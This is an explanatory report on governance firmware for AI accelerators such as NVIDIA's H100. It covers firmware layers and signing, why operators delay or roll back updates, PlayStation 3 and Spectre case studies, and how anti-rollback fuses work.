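# Refusing, delaying and rolling back governance firmware on AI accelerators

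## What software an AI accelerator runs and who can change it

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. One example is NVIDIA's H100, a data-center graphics processing unit (GPU) of the Hopper generation. An accelerator needs both ordinary software on the server around it and firmware, the low-level software that starts and manages the hardware. "Governance firmware" is signed firmware with an added function that serves a rule or an agreement, such as proving which country the chip is in. Policy researchers have proposed it largely as a way to enforce export controls. A new chip could leave the factory with it, but a chip already in a data center will have it only if somebody installs it there and leaves it in place.

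The operator is the company or agency that runs the servers, whether or not it owns them. The vendor, here NVIDIA, designs the chip and signs its firmware. One hypothetical operator bought 1,024 servers in 2024, each with eight H100s, for a total of 8,192 H100s. It has customers, a maintenance calendar and staff with administrator passwords. If a government now wanted those chips to report their location, and NVIDIA had published firmware for the purpose, who could make the change and who could stop it would depend a good deal on which piece of software contains the new function.

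### From power-on to a running program

| Layer | Where it sits | Who signs it | Who installs it | After a reboot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boot code | Read-only memory in the GPU | Nobody; it is part of the chip | NVIDIA, at manufacture | Unchanged |
| VBIOS | Flash memory on the GPU board | NVIDIA | The operator | Stays |
| GSP firmware | Files on the server's disk | NVIDIA | Whoever installs the driver | The driver loads it again |
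| Driver | The server's disk | The GPU checks no signature | The operator, or a tenant with its own virtual machine | Loads again from disk |
| CUDA libraries | The server's disk | The GPU checks no signature | The operator, a tenant or a programmer | Stay on disk |
| Management controllers | Flash memory on the motherboard and GPU tray | The server maker or NVIDIA | The operator | Stays |

Startup begins with code that neither party can change. Each H100 has a small controller, the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), which starts from read-only memory as soon as the power comes on, without waiting for the server's main processor (Linux kernel documentation, *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*). Some boards also have a separate security chip, the external root of trust (EROT), which starts even earlier. This chip controls the board's flash memory and is the root of trust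 for updates to it, according to a reply in the developer-forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller*. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), which reconstructs the H100's startup from scattered documents and its own experiments, reports that the EROT and the FSP's boot code both check the FSP's firmware before it runs.

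The flash memory holds the VBIOS, the firmware that starts the GPU board. The operator has to update it deliberately. NVIDIA's *About Firmware Updates* describes the process for the DGX H100, NVIDIA's own eight-GPU server. Staff download a package from NVIDIA's support portal, log in with the server's own user name and password, and write the new version, which takes effect after a power cycle. Buyers of other brands get the firmware from the server maker. For example, Dell's *PowerEdge* article on GPU firmware directs customers to Dell's support site for the right file.

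NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2* lists an update time of 11 minutes and 11 seconds for one server's GPU tray, the part that holds the eight GPUs, starting from the March 2026 release. If the example operator's servers were all DGX machines on that release, updating their GPU trays would take about 191 server-hours, excluding power cycles. NVIDIA's update tool can work through a list of servers, so the calendar time could be much shorter.

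GSP firmware instead comes with the driver. It runs on the GPU System Processor, a controller inside the GPU that takes over setup and management tasks from the server's main processor. According to NVIDIA's *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware*, part of the manual for driver 575.64, the firmware files are stored on the server's disk in a folder named with the driver's version number. Each time the driver starts on an H100, it waits for the FSP to finish its own secure boot, then sends the FSP a message with the memory address of a small starter program, the program's hash and signature, and some startup parameters. The FSP checks the signature and runs the starter program, which authenticates and launches the main GSP firmware. Older Ampere GPUs launch the firmware through a longer sequence, in which the driver has to extract some of the code from the VBIOS.

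A governance function could therefore reach the chip through either the VBIOS or the GSP firmware. In the VBIOS, it would survive reboots and driver changes, but the operator would first have to choose to write it to flash. In the GSP firmware, it would arrive with a routine driver update and disappear if someone reinstalled the old driver. When a cloud company assigns a whole GPU to a customer's virtual machine, the driver runs inside that machine, so the customer, not the operator, supplies the GSP firmware as part of the disk image. The example operator could update every VBIOS in its fleet and still have customers loading GSP firmware from 2024.

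The driver itself can be modified. Gu and colleagues added their own code to NVIDIA's kernel module, the part of the driver that runs inside the operating system, and used it to intercept commands passing between the server and the GPU. The module was the only open-source component of the system they studied. A user in the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* loaded a modified kernel module and found that NVIDIA's check of the GPU's software still passed. According to the reply, the check covers the VBIOS, the fuses and the firmware that the driver loads, but does not directly cover the kernel driver. A location or metering function implemented only in the driver would therefore be easy to remove.

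The CUDA libraries sit above the driver, and programs use them to send calculations to the GPU. They have had their own version numbers since CUDA 11, according to the release notes for NVIDIA's 580 series of drivers (NVIDIA, 2025). But one layer can still depend on the version of another. Driver 570.195.03 will not start on certain Hopper GPUs whose VBIOS is older than a given version, according to NVIDIA's notes for that release.

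The server also has a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the motherboard with its own memory and network connection. Technicians use it to access the server remotely, and it can update GPU firmware without going through the main operating system. The GPU tray has a management controller too. Both controllers run updatable firmware, which can also be out of date.

Software can also read and change configuration settings on the GPU through the FSP, without a firmware update. The kernel documentation calls these settings "knobs", and examples include error correction, confidential computing and the links between GPUs. Each has an active value for the current boot and a persistent value for later boots. If a vendor built a governance function as a setting of this kind, an operator could install the right firmware and leave the function switched off.

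### Why the operator can choose firmware but cannot write it

NVIDIA signs a firmware file using a pair of keys, one private and one public. It runs the file through a hash function, which reduces it to a short string that changes if even one bit of the file changes, then computes the signature from that string and the private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone with the public key can check whether the signature matches the file, but nobody can produce a matching signature for another file without the private key. For the starter program on Hopper, the hash is SHA-384 and the signature is RSA with a 3,072-bit key. The public key comes in the same message as the signature, so the chip also needs its own fixed reference to check that key against. Otherwise an operator could make a new pair of keys and sign any file with it.

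Suppose an engineer at the example operator deletes the location check from a new firmware image. The image's hash changes, so the signature no longer matches and the GPU will not run the image. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), secure boot allows only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and the hardware blocks changes to that firmware between loading and the next reset. The engineer could run her own version only with a stolen key or by exploiting a flaw in the checking code.

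The operator can still run an older NVIDIA image, because the signature on an image from 2024 still matches it today. Gu and colleagues point out that secure boot cannot detect whether a genuine image has known flaws or whether NVIDIA has since revoked it. Two further mechanisms deal with old versions. In attestation, the chip signs a statement of the firmware and configuration it is running, which lets an outsider see which version is in use. Anti-rollback makes the chip reject firmware older than a stored minimum version. Without them, NVIDIA decides which images can run, and the operator chooses which of those to run and when.

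### What governance firmware would do, and why old chips matter

Location verification is the function closest to use. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes a method in which servers at known locations send the chip a short message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away.

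Metering counts the work a chip performs, so that a regulator could compare the total with what the operator has declared. Licensing lets the chip run at full capability only while it holds a valid authorization, and offline licensing does so without a network connection. Some proposals would also limit how many accelerators an operator can link together. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) reserves this option for cases where the risks and the law justify it.

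Chips already sold matter because export controls are much less effective after delivery. CNAS describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a Malaysian shell company, installed 2,400 AI chips in a local data center to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Future chips could have better protection built in. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect the share of secure chips to rise gradually as operators replace old hardware, and they propose firmware updates, which need no physical redesign. They don't name the layer to be updated, but they write of revising "the code closest to the hardware", which fits the code in flash memory better than the driver package.

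A firmware update that adds location checks would probably not be very hard to write. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that the chips already have the communication hardware, so NVIDIA would only need to issue a firmware update. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an estimate by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that implementation could take as little as six months. The institute also expects location checks to require 100 to 500 new timing servers, each costing roughly $25,000 a year, for a total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

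The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, has called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster says NVIDIA staff told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. NVIDIA put nothing in writing and has not confirmed the conversation, so Foster's account is weaker evidence than a public statement would be, but it is consistent with the engineering argument.

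It is less clear whether the checks would be worth having. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University, concludes that timed checks backed by physical inspections would give regulators useful leads at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". It also finds significant shortcomings that it says the debate has neglected. Metering and licensing are further off. Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* says that location checks can use functions already on advanced chips, but that other mechanisms may need years of research before anyone can implement them securely. CNAS adds that commercial security features do not usually have to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware, and the owner of a smuggled chip may be such an attacker.

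NVIDIA's July 2026 component list for the DGX H100 shows no sign of licensing or metering firmware for data-center accelerators. CNAS and Burga discuss both as things to build, and Hendrycks and colleagues treat licensing the same way. This does not prove that no vendor has shipped such firmware, and CNAS says some firms sell "operating licenses" that allow remote deactivation of certain chip features, without specifying the firms or chips. NVIDIA publicly opposes anything that could switch a chip off remotely. In August 2025 it said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025).

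Location checking, however, is in use. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on November 30, 2026 NVIDIA announced it would require neoclouds outside the United States, the newer companies whose main business is renting out accelerators, to use its free Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool uses server telemetry and communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be, and it covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Its weakness, shared with everything above the firmware, is that the operator has to install it and keep it running.

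### The operator's choices and the pressures on them

An operator that does not want a governance function, or does not want it yet, can refuse the update and keep its 8,192 GPUs on the last version without the function. It can also delay the update until it has finished its own tests or until the next maintenance window, which looks the same as refusal to an outsider until some deadline passes. Or it can install the new firmware, perhaps in time for an inspection, and later roll back to an older version that NVIDIA also signed.

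An accelerator can also run air-gapped, with no outside network connection, so that software and data enter only on portable media. Its firmware may be fully up to date and its location function working, but no timing message ever reaches it. Burga regards this as the easy way around location checks but also a conspicuous one, since a chip that stops responding no longer provides evidence that it is where it should be. That is a drawback for a smuggler, but a defense agency or a hospital group with an isolated cluster would also be unresponsive, for legitimate reasons, and a regulator would need some other way to tell them apart.

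Technical, commercial and legal pressure can each push an operator to install the update. Technical pressure makes the old firmware stop working or lose its usefulness: the chip rejects it, a new driver will not start on it, or a license runs out. Commercial pressure works through what the vendor sells and supports. NVIDIA's demand that neoclouds use Fleet Intelligence is commercial because it is a company's condition for its customers, even if NVIDIA announced it shortly before its chief executive was due to face Congress, according to the headline on Stanciuc's (2026) report, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*. Legal pressure comes from statutes, export licenses and penalties. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would add to it by requiring ways to verify where advanced AI chips are.

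Commercial, legal and technical pressure affect different operators. A company that rents H100s to the public from a known address has customers, contracts and a government to answer to, so commercial and legal pressure both affect it. Someone holding smuggled chips has no support contract to lose and is already breaking the law, which leaves only technical pressure. That pressure works only through firmware that is already on the chip or that the holder has their own reason to install.

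## How operators refuse or postpone an update

An operator can refuse or postpone new GPU firmware by doing nothing. According to NVIDIA's *Known Issues*, the DGX H100 does not download firmware by itself, and the operator's staff must start every step of an update. An operator with no objection to a new function might still leave it uninstalled for months, so a regulator who treats every delay as resistance will often be wrong.

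### Updating one DGX H100

The archive on NVIDIA's support portal holds separate packages for the motherboard tray, which carries the main processors and the BMC, and for the GPU tray. Before installing them, staff move users' jobs to other servers and stop all GPU activity. Even running nvidia-smi, NVIDIA's status command, can prevent the VBIOS update. The table below follows the order in NVIDIA's *Firmware Update Steps*, and the tray times come from the July 2026 release.

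| Step | What the operator's staff do | Documented time |
|---|---|---|
| Download | Fetch the archive from the support portal | None given |
| Clear the server | Move jobs away and stop all GPU activity | None given |
| Motherboard tray | Update and restart the BMC, then update the other parts | 85 minutes in sequence, or about 69 in parallel |
| GPU tray | Write firmware to the whole tray, then power-cycle the server by command | About 11 minutes, plus the restart |
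| Check | Compare the installed versions with those in the package | None given |
| Backup copies | Copy the new BMC and BIOS firmware to their backup memory | None given |
| Mains power | Unplug every power supply, wait and reconnect | 5 to 6 minutes, plus up to 10 for the BMC to return |
| Network cards | Update the ConnectX-7 adapters | About 30 minutes |

Staff can change a VBIOS from another building, because new firmware on the GPU tray takes effect after a power cycle triggered by command. New firmware on the motherboard's security chips and programmable logic takes effect only after the mains power is cut, so somebody has to unplug the server unless the racks have remotely controlled power strips.

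This procedure gives NVIDIA no way to send a release to a server unasked. The update commands need the BMC's password, which the operator holds. GSP firmware is a partial exception because it comes with the driver. A server that installs Linux package updates automatically could receive new GSP firmware without anyone approving that particular release. But the operator chose the automatic updates, and can keep the driver at one version instead.

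An operator can also refuse half of a release. The motherboard and GPU trays have separate packages, so it can install every motherboard fix and leave the GPU tray's firmware unchanged. It can't choose among updates within the GPU tray, because NVIDIA's tool writes the VBIOS together with the firmware for the tray's management controller and the switches that link the GPUs. If NVIDIA put a location check in the VBIOS, an operator that refused it would also miss later fixes to the rest of the tray.

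Going without updates may not matter much for an H100. An operator that stopped updating its GPU trays in December 2025 has so far missed very little. NVIDIA lists no GPU tray fixes for its July 2026 release, which its current instructions still use for the GPU tray. The VBIOS in that release has the same version number as the one in December's *Version 25.12.2*, and the management controller is the only listed tray component with a new version. As the H100 ages, NVIDIA will probably have fewer fixes to bundle with a function that operators don't want.

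Long delays make the eventual update more complicated. A DGX still running version 1.0.0 from 2023 has to move to version 1.1.3 before it can take the September 2024 release. An operator that skips the intermediate step has to reset the machine to factory settings. Updates also sometimes fail. NVIDIA shows an example that stopped at 98%, which the operator should fix by retrying the update. Running a heavy workload during the update can leave a component unusable. According to Dell's *NVIDIA HGX H100 Baseboard update may fail*, the GPU update fails its inventory check on some Dell servers if the server is switched off.

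### What the update costs in GPU-hours

NVIDIA estimates that an update takes about 90 minutes for the two trays and 30 minutes for the network cards, or two hours per server. The example operator, with 8,192 GPUs, would lose 16,384 GPU-hours, which is 0.02% of the roughly 71.8 million GPU-hours its fleet has in a year. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, updating the whole fleet would cost about $33,000 in lost rent.

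NVIDIA's documented update times have been stable. The April 2024 edition of the guide (NVIDIA, 2024) listed 88 minutes for updating the motherboard tray in sequence and 11 minutes for the GPU tray. The *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.1* lists about 85 minutes for the motherboard tray on the newer DGX B200.

The computing time lost to an update depends on what the servers are doing. A cloud company renting out single servers could update 32 at a time and finish in 64 hours, with about 3% of its fleet out of service at any moment. If one training run instead used all 8,192 GPUs and needed every one of them to continue, updating in batches of 32 servers would stop the run for the full 64 hours, losing 524,288 GPU-hours, or 0.7% of the cluster's yearly total. This operator should update every server at once, between runs.

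Early versions of NVIDIA's update tool updated servers one at a time, which made updates harder to carry out. NVIDIA added parallel updates in version 2.0.5, but an operator in the middle of a two-month training run still has a good reason to wait until the run ends.

### Downtime or the risk of a bad release

An operator may also wait because the new firmware could be faulty. Version 1.6.0 of the firmware for NVIDIA's Hopper-generation HGX, an eight-GPU assembly supplied to server makers, had a known issue that could make a GPU "fall off the bus" during boot, meaning that the server could no longer communicate with it. The issue occurred in Protected PCIe mode, a confidential-computing mode for servers with several linked GPUs. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* advises users of this mode to install version 1.7.0 instead.

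A release with a fault like this one can pass an operator's tests. A company that tried version 1.6.0 only in the ordinary mode would have seen nothing unusual, and its confidential-computing customers would have found the problem. Operators have another reason to test before installing, because NVIDIA doesn't support going back to 1.7.1 or earlier once a Secure AI system has moved to 1.8.0. NVIDIA does not say how many servers the 1.6.0 fault affected, so we can't tell from it how often releases go wrong.

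A small chance of a serious fault can add more expected downtime than the update itself. If a release has probability *p* of idling the fleet for *t* hours, the expected loss is *p* × *t* hours per GPU. A 2% chance of a 100-hour outage therefore adds an expected loss of two hours, the same as the planned downtime for the update.

Waiting doesn't shorten the two hours of downtime, although the operator may be able to combine them with other maintenance. It does lower the risk of a fault, because other companies install the release first and report what breaks. The operator can also try the release on 16 of its servers. A fault that would have idled the whole fleet then idles 1.6% of it, and the expected loss drops from two hours per GPU to about two minutes. Downtime explains why an operator would wait for the next gap in its schedule, but the risk of faults better explains a delay of several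 months.

Delaying an update can also prolong a fault. With version 28.39.3560 of the ConnectX-7 network-card firmware, GPUs in some DGX H100 and H200 servers could drop off the bus after running for a long time, according to NVIDIA's *Fixed Known Issues*. A power cycle restored them temporarily, and NVIDIA recommended newer card firmware to prevent the problem. The faulty version was part of the September 2024 release, so operators that installed that release promptly and then stopped updating kept the fault.

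Evidence from operators gives both explanations some support. *Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management* (2022) examined 132 delayed patching tasks over four years at two healthcare organizations and found that 54% of the delays occurred during deployment, often because the organizations could not allow services to go down. Some patches needed several reboots, which didn't fit into the usual four-hour window, so staff scheduled these patches for a special window outside business hours. For these patches, finding a suitable time to restart was a bigger problem than the total hours lost.

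The way hospitals patch general-purpose servers is at best a rough guide to how AI companies would handle updates. In Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Server Management Interfaces Are Exposing Passwords To Anyone*, Mark Stockley of the security company ThreatDown says administrators have a different worry about firmware. They often cannot physically reach the machines they manage, and they fear that updating the management controller will cut off their remote access.

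At Meta, fear of faults and a shortage of maintenance slots each accounted for about two months of the delay in updating network card firmware. *From ASIC to Fleet* (Gupta, Duyck and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a card's vendor supplied new firmware, the vendor, the server manufacturer and Meta took 7 to 10 weeks to check it. Meta's maintenance system then took servers out of production in batches, updated them and returned them to service. It needed about 60 days at best to reach 90% of the fleet.

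### How long firmware stays out of date

If those stages follow one another, a vendor's network-card release would take 109 to 130 days to reach 90% of Meta's fleet. Installation took more than 120 days to reach the last servers, which would bring the total to about six months. The delay counted from publication would be shorter, because some of the checking happens before the vendor publishes the release. Even though Meta wanted this firmware, a regulator that allowed 60 days from publication would probably find many of Meta's servers in breach.

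The last of Meta's servers were slow to update because several servers share one sled, a removable unit in the rack, and the maintenance system skipped a sled if any server in it was under repair. This left 5% to 10% of the fleet out of reach. Meta then built a tool that could update the servers around a single network card, and one release finished in under four weeks. Better scheduling can evidently shorten a rollout a good deal, at least for a company that can write its own tools.

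Measurements across many companies exist for baseboard management controllers (BMCs), which are a useful comparison because operators have to update them deliberately, as they do a VBIOS. The largest recent measurement comes from HD Moore, founder of the security company runZero, who presented two scans in August 2026. He examined 126,761 controllers inside corporate networks and found at least one critical vulnerability in nearly 29% of them, or almost 37,000, according to TechSpot. Among more than 86,000 controllers exposed to the public internet, the share was 54%.

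These figures overstate neglect in one respect. As many as 75,000 of the exposed controllers had a weakness, first catalogued in 2013, that updating the firmware may not remove because it lies in the authentication protocol itself. Moore counted vulnerable machines and did not measure how long available updates had gone uninstalled.

Kopriva (2022), in *Over 20 thousand servers have their iLO interfaces exposed to the internet*, comes closer to measuring delay. He found 22,120 internet addresses with an exposed iLO, the management controller in Hewlett Packard Enterprise servers. A significant number of the fourth-generation controllers (he gives no exact share) still ran firmware older than version 2.53, which fixed an easily exploited 2017 flaw rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity. Their operators had left the flaw unpatched for more than four years. Kopriva warned national and corporate security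 teams, and about two weeks later the number of exposed controllers had fallen by only 2.7%.

An older, less reliable figure comes from The Register (2014), which reported that half of the 230,000 exposed controllers found in a scan by the researcher Dan Farmer ran vulnerable 13-year-old firmware. Version 1.5 of the management protocol dates from 2001, so the 13 years may be the age of the protocol version rather than the firmware.

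Operators that leave a controller open to the internet are also likely to be careless about updates, so the public scans cannot represent well-run AI data centers. Moore's internal scan is better evidence. Together with Meta's figures, it suggests that updates take anywhere from months at a company with a dedicated team to years at companies where nobody is responsible for firmware. Even a serious security flaw does not get every operator to update, and a location check offers the operator less benefit than a security fix.

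### The PlayStation 3 update of 2010

Sony used an update to remove Linux support from the PlayStation 3. The console went on sale in 2006 with a feature called "Install Other OS", which let owners run Linux. Its Cell processor was fast at scientific calculations for the price, so some research groups bought consoles as computing hardware. The largest of these buyers, the Air Force Research Laboratory in Rome, New York, built a cluster called Condor from about 1,700 PlayStation 3s, together with ordinary servers and GPUs.

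In January 2010 the hacker George Hotz published a method that used the PlayStation 3's Linux feature to get past some of the console's protections. Sony announced in March that it would remove the feature for security reasons in version 3.21 of the system software, due on April 1. Owners could decline the update and keep Linux, but they could then no longer sign in to the PlayStation Network, which ended online play, or use games and Blu-ray discs that required the new version.

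The Air Force had much less to lose by refusing the update, because its consoles did not need Sony's network or new games. The laboratory could leave them on the old software, and it unveiled the finished cluster in December 2010, eight months after the update. But it told the technology site Ars Technica in May 2010 that consoles sent to Sony for repair came back with software that would not run Linux. It could not use new consoles as replacements either, since Sony had already dropped the feature from the slimmer model it introduced in 2009. The laboratory could keep running its working consoles, but any that failed would be hard to replace.

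An H100 operator that refuses an update could still receive the new firmware on replacement GPU boards, which arrive with whatever VBIOS the vendor installed. If that firmware can't be rolled back to an older version, the new function spreads through the fleet as failed boards are replaced. This could take years for a large operator with few failures.

Owners began suing Sony in California in April 2010, arguing that it had taken away a feature they had paid for. A federal court dismissed all their claims by the end of 2011, but an appeals court revived part of the case in 2014. Sony agreed to settle in 2016 without admitting wrongdoing, but the judge did not approve the agreement. The final settlement came in 2018, eight years after the first lawsuits. Sony paid $3.75 million into a fund, and eligible owners could claim up to $65 per console, but the refusers never got the feature back.

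The update also gave skilled people who had been content with the official Linux feature a reason to attack Sony's signing system. In December 2010 a group called fail0verflow, which wanted to make Linux run on every PlayStation 3 again, showed that Sony had made a mathematical mistake in signing its software that allowed them to calculate its private key. With the key, people could sign software that the console would accept as Sony's own. Somebody else might have found the mistake eventually, even without the update. A vendor that adds unwanted functions to the accelerators of universities and research laboratories would likewise risk giving skilled users a reason to attack its signing system.

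### The Spectre and Meltdown updates of 2018

Unlike the PlayStation owners, who objected to what their update did, many operators in 2018 held off on installing updates whose purpose they supported. On January 3, researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two families of flaws in the main processors of most computers. Processors save time by guessing what a program will do next and starting the work early. This early work left traces that let one program read secrets, such as passwords, from another program or from the operating system. Cloud companies were especially exposed because unrelated customers share their processors.

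The fixes included operating-system updates that separated the system's memory more strictly from that of ordinary programs. For one variant of Spectre, many Intel machines also needed new microcode, a form of firmware inside the processor. Both kinds of fix could slow a computer down. Red Hat, a Linux company, measured performance losses of 8% to 19% on some database workloads and 2% to 5% on scientific computing.

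A lasting slowdown wastes far more GPU time than installing the update. If firmware made the example fleet 2% slower, the fleet would lose the equivalent of 175 hours per GPU each year, compared with two hours for the installation. Even a 0.1% slowdown would waste almost nine hours a year. An operator considering a metering function should therefore care much more about its effect on speed than about the maintenance window, and a vendor that wants operators to install it would benefit from publishing measurements of that effect.

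Then the microcode turned out to be faulty. On January 11 Intel acknowledged reports that servers with its Haswell and Broadwell processors were rebooting more often after the update. On January 22 it asked computer makers, cloud companies and users to stop installing the current versions. Several companies had already acted, including Red Hat, which withdrew the new microcode from its packages. On January 27 Microsoft released an update that switched off the affected protection in Windows, and said it knew of no attacks that had used that variant of Spectre against customers. Intel had a corrected version of the microcode for Haswell and Broadwell by the end of February.

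For about seven weeks, the cautious operators were better off. Waiting left them open to an attack that nobody had yet seen in use, while operators that had installed the microcode at once had unstable servers. Few operators will have forgotten this, and it is probably the best argument an honest operator can make for testing governance firmware before installing it, since the original release came from a careful vendor that had known about the security flaws for months.

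In April 2018 Intel said that it would not produce the new microcode for several older processor families, partly because customers mostly ran them in closed systems with less exposure to attack. Some operators who did get the updates installed them but turned off the protections. Linux had settings for this, and from 2019 a single startup option disabled most of the protections. Owners of isolated scientific clusters had a reasonable case for using it, because they trusted everyone who could run programs there. Operators could likewise turn off a governance function if it were built as a setting.

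Paul Turner, an engineer at Google, devised retpoline, a way of compiling software that blocked the troublesome variant of Spectre without relying on the new microcode. Google said in January 2018 that it had protected its cloud services by December 2017, with almost no loss of speed. It could do this because it controlled its own software and employed people able to rewrite it. Its researchers had also helped discover the flaws, which gave it months of warning that most operators didn't have.

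### Which operators can hold out

Operators differ in how easily they can test an update, and in how much a vendor can demand of them. A hospital group with four GPU servers would have to give up a quarter of its capacity to test a release on one of them, so it will probably install what its server maker recommends or install nothing. The example operator can set aside 16 servers with little effect on its capacity.

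Neoclouds have the staff to test firmware but depend on NVIDIA for their next delivery of chips. Reports that NVIDIA requires overseas neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence don't mention a similar requirement for the largest American cloud companies. The difference may reflect the larger companies' greater bargaining power, or NVIDIA may have started where it thought smuggling was most likely.

The largest buyers are in a stronger position to refuse, because a vendor can't easily do without their business. They can decide when to install firmware, but even they can't make a vendor write the fixes they want. Gupta and colleagues report that Meta waited 52 weeks for one network-card vendor to fix a fault that could disconnect several servers at once. For another fault, the vendor told Meta that its design made a proper fix impossible, and a workaround took 22 months to reach the whole fleet.

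Meta responded by designing its own network card and writing the firmware for it. In one case, its engineers had a fix for a serious memory-corruption fault ready for release five weeks after opening the incident. Installing it took roughly another six weeks. Fixes from outside vendors had typically taken around five months. Meta is now adapting these methods for MTIA, its in-house AI accelerator.

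Google designs its own accelerators, the Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Firmware Security's *Google documents internals firmware usage* (2017) quotes the company as saying that it controls and builds its servers' startup components, and that the servers can check the components' signatures at each boot or update. Automated systems keep the servers on current versions. Google could therefore roll out governance firmware on its TPUs faster than almost any NVIDIA customer could on its H100s, if it chose to.

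Google could choose not to add a location check to the firmware on its TPUs. It could also remove one later. The example operator cannot remove a location check from NVIDIA's firmware because it lacks NVIDIA's private key, but Google holds both the signing key and the servers, so it can sign a version without the check whenever it likes, and the chip will accept it. Persuading NVIDIA to add a check would not affect TPUs. A government that wanted one on TPUs would have to deal with Google directly and find a way to confirm the result that did not rely on Google's signature alone.

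## How fuses stop a return to older firmware

An operator that has installed governance firmware can often go back to the previous release, because the vendor's signature on that release is still valid. Anti-rollback prevents this by rejecting any firmware image whose security version number is below a minimum stored on the chip. The chip stores this minimum in fuses, which are one-time programmable bits that can change from 0 to 1 but never back.

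The security version number is separate from the release number. A vendor can publish ten releases with the same security version number and raise that number only when it wants to be able to block all earlier releases. The signature has to cover the security version number. Otherwise an operator could write a higher number into an old image, and the signature would still match.

### The check at startup

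The check is short:

1. The boot code checks the vendor's signature on the image.
2. It reads the image's security version number, *s*, and works out the current minimum, *m*, from the fuses.
3. If *s* is at least *m*, the image can run. If *s* is lower, the boot code rejects the image, even though the signature is genuine.
4. If the image asks for a new minimum, *r*, that is higher than *m*, startup code burns more fuses until the minimum equals *r*.

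After a successful start, the minimum is therefore max(*m*, *r*). An image should never specify a minimum above its own number, because it would lock itself out. CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification*, part of the open chip-security design Caliptra, rejects entries that break this rule.

Designs differ in how soon they raise the minimum. NVIDIA's *Rollback Protection* covers the Jetson Orin, a family of small computers for robots and other devices, where *r* equals *s*, so the first start of a newer image burns the fuses up to that image's number. Caliptra does the same for its core firmware but lets a vendor set *r* separately for some other components. A vendor could set a minimum of only 7 for a component numbered 10, which would still allow a return to versions 7 to 9 until a later release raised the minimum.

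The vendor chooses *s* and *r* and signs them into the image. The operator only has to install and start the image, and the chip's startup code burns the fuses. Caliptra only lets code in read-only memory, which runs before any replaceable firmware, burn them. This guards against sabotage, because malicious software could otherwise raise the minimum above every existing release and leave the chip with no firmware it could run.

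A board that has never started a newer image keeps running its old one. If the board's minimum version has gone up and someone then writes the old image back, the board stops during startup. NVIDIA's Jetson manual shows this with a startup component that had moved to version 3. Staff write version 1 to both of the device's storage slots, and at the next start the device reports that it expected version 3 but found version 1, and halts. The chip is undamaged, but somebody has to supply an acceptable image before it will work again. Caliptra avoids this during ordinary updates by checking the version number before installation and rejecting the whole package if it is too old.

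Boards often keep two copies of their firmware so that a failed update does not disable them. On DRIVE, NVIDIA's computer for cars, startup software sets the minimum allowed version from whichever copy has the lower version number, according to NVIDIA's *Ratcheting*. This keeps the backup usable, but an owner can stop the minimum from rising by never updating the backup. A vendor that copied this design for governance firmware would need to make sure both copies were updated.

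### An example with three releases

Suppose an accelerator has eight fuses for this purpose, and three are already burned. The vendor publishes release A without a location check, release B with one, and release C, which fixes some faults in B and raises the minimum.

| Release started | Security version number | Minimum it asks for | Fuses burned afterwards | Releases that can still run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
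| A | 3 | 3 | 3 of 8 | A, B and C |
| B | 4 | 3 | 3 of 8 | A, B and C |
| C | 5 | 4 | 4 of 8 | B and C |

An operator that tries B for two months and finds that it crashes can return to A. Once C has started, the operator can go back to B but not to A, so every release it can run has the location check. An operator that moves directly from A to C is in the same position. An operator that stays on A keeps a minimum of 3, whatever the vendor publishes.

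The vendor could have made B raise the minimum itself. That would have made the location check permanent from the first day, but if B had a fault, chips running it couldn't have gone back to older firmware while they waited for the vendor to fix it.

### How long a fuse field lasts

In the example, each increase in the minimum burns one more fuse, and the value is the number of burned fuses. Engineers call this a thermometer code. Binary numbers would fit far larger values into the same space, since eight bits can represent 0 to 255, but they don't work for this counter because burned fuses can't be cleared. In binary, 3 is 011 and 4 is 100, so going from 3 to 4 would require clearing two fuses. From 3, a three-fuse field could only increase to 111, or 7, and then it couldn't increase again.

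Every increase has to burn at least one fuse, so a field of *N* fuses can record at most *N* increases after the chip leaves the factory, whatever code it uses. A thermometer code reaches that limit. Binary is still useful for a value that the manufacturer writes once and never changes.

Some designs use more than one fuse per step. CHIPS Alliance recommends three per step in the fields it adds for other components, and the step counts as done if any of the three reads as burned. A fuse is much more likely to fail by staying at 0 than by turning into a 1, so the extra fuses help keep the minimum firmware version from dropping. At three fuses per step, 64 fuses provide 21 steps.

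| How often the vendor raises the minimum | 64 fuses, one per step | 64 fuses, three per step |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 64 years | 21 years |
| Every three months | 16 years | 5 years 3 months |
| Every month | 5 years 4 months | 1 year 9 months |
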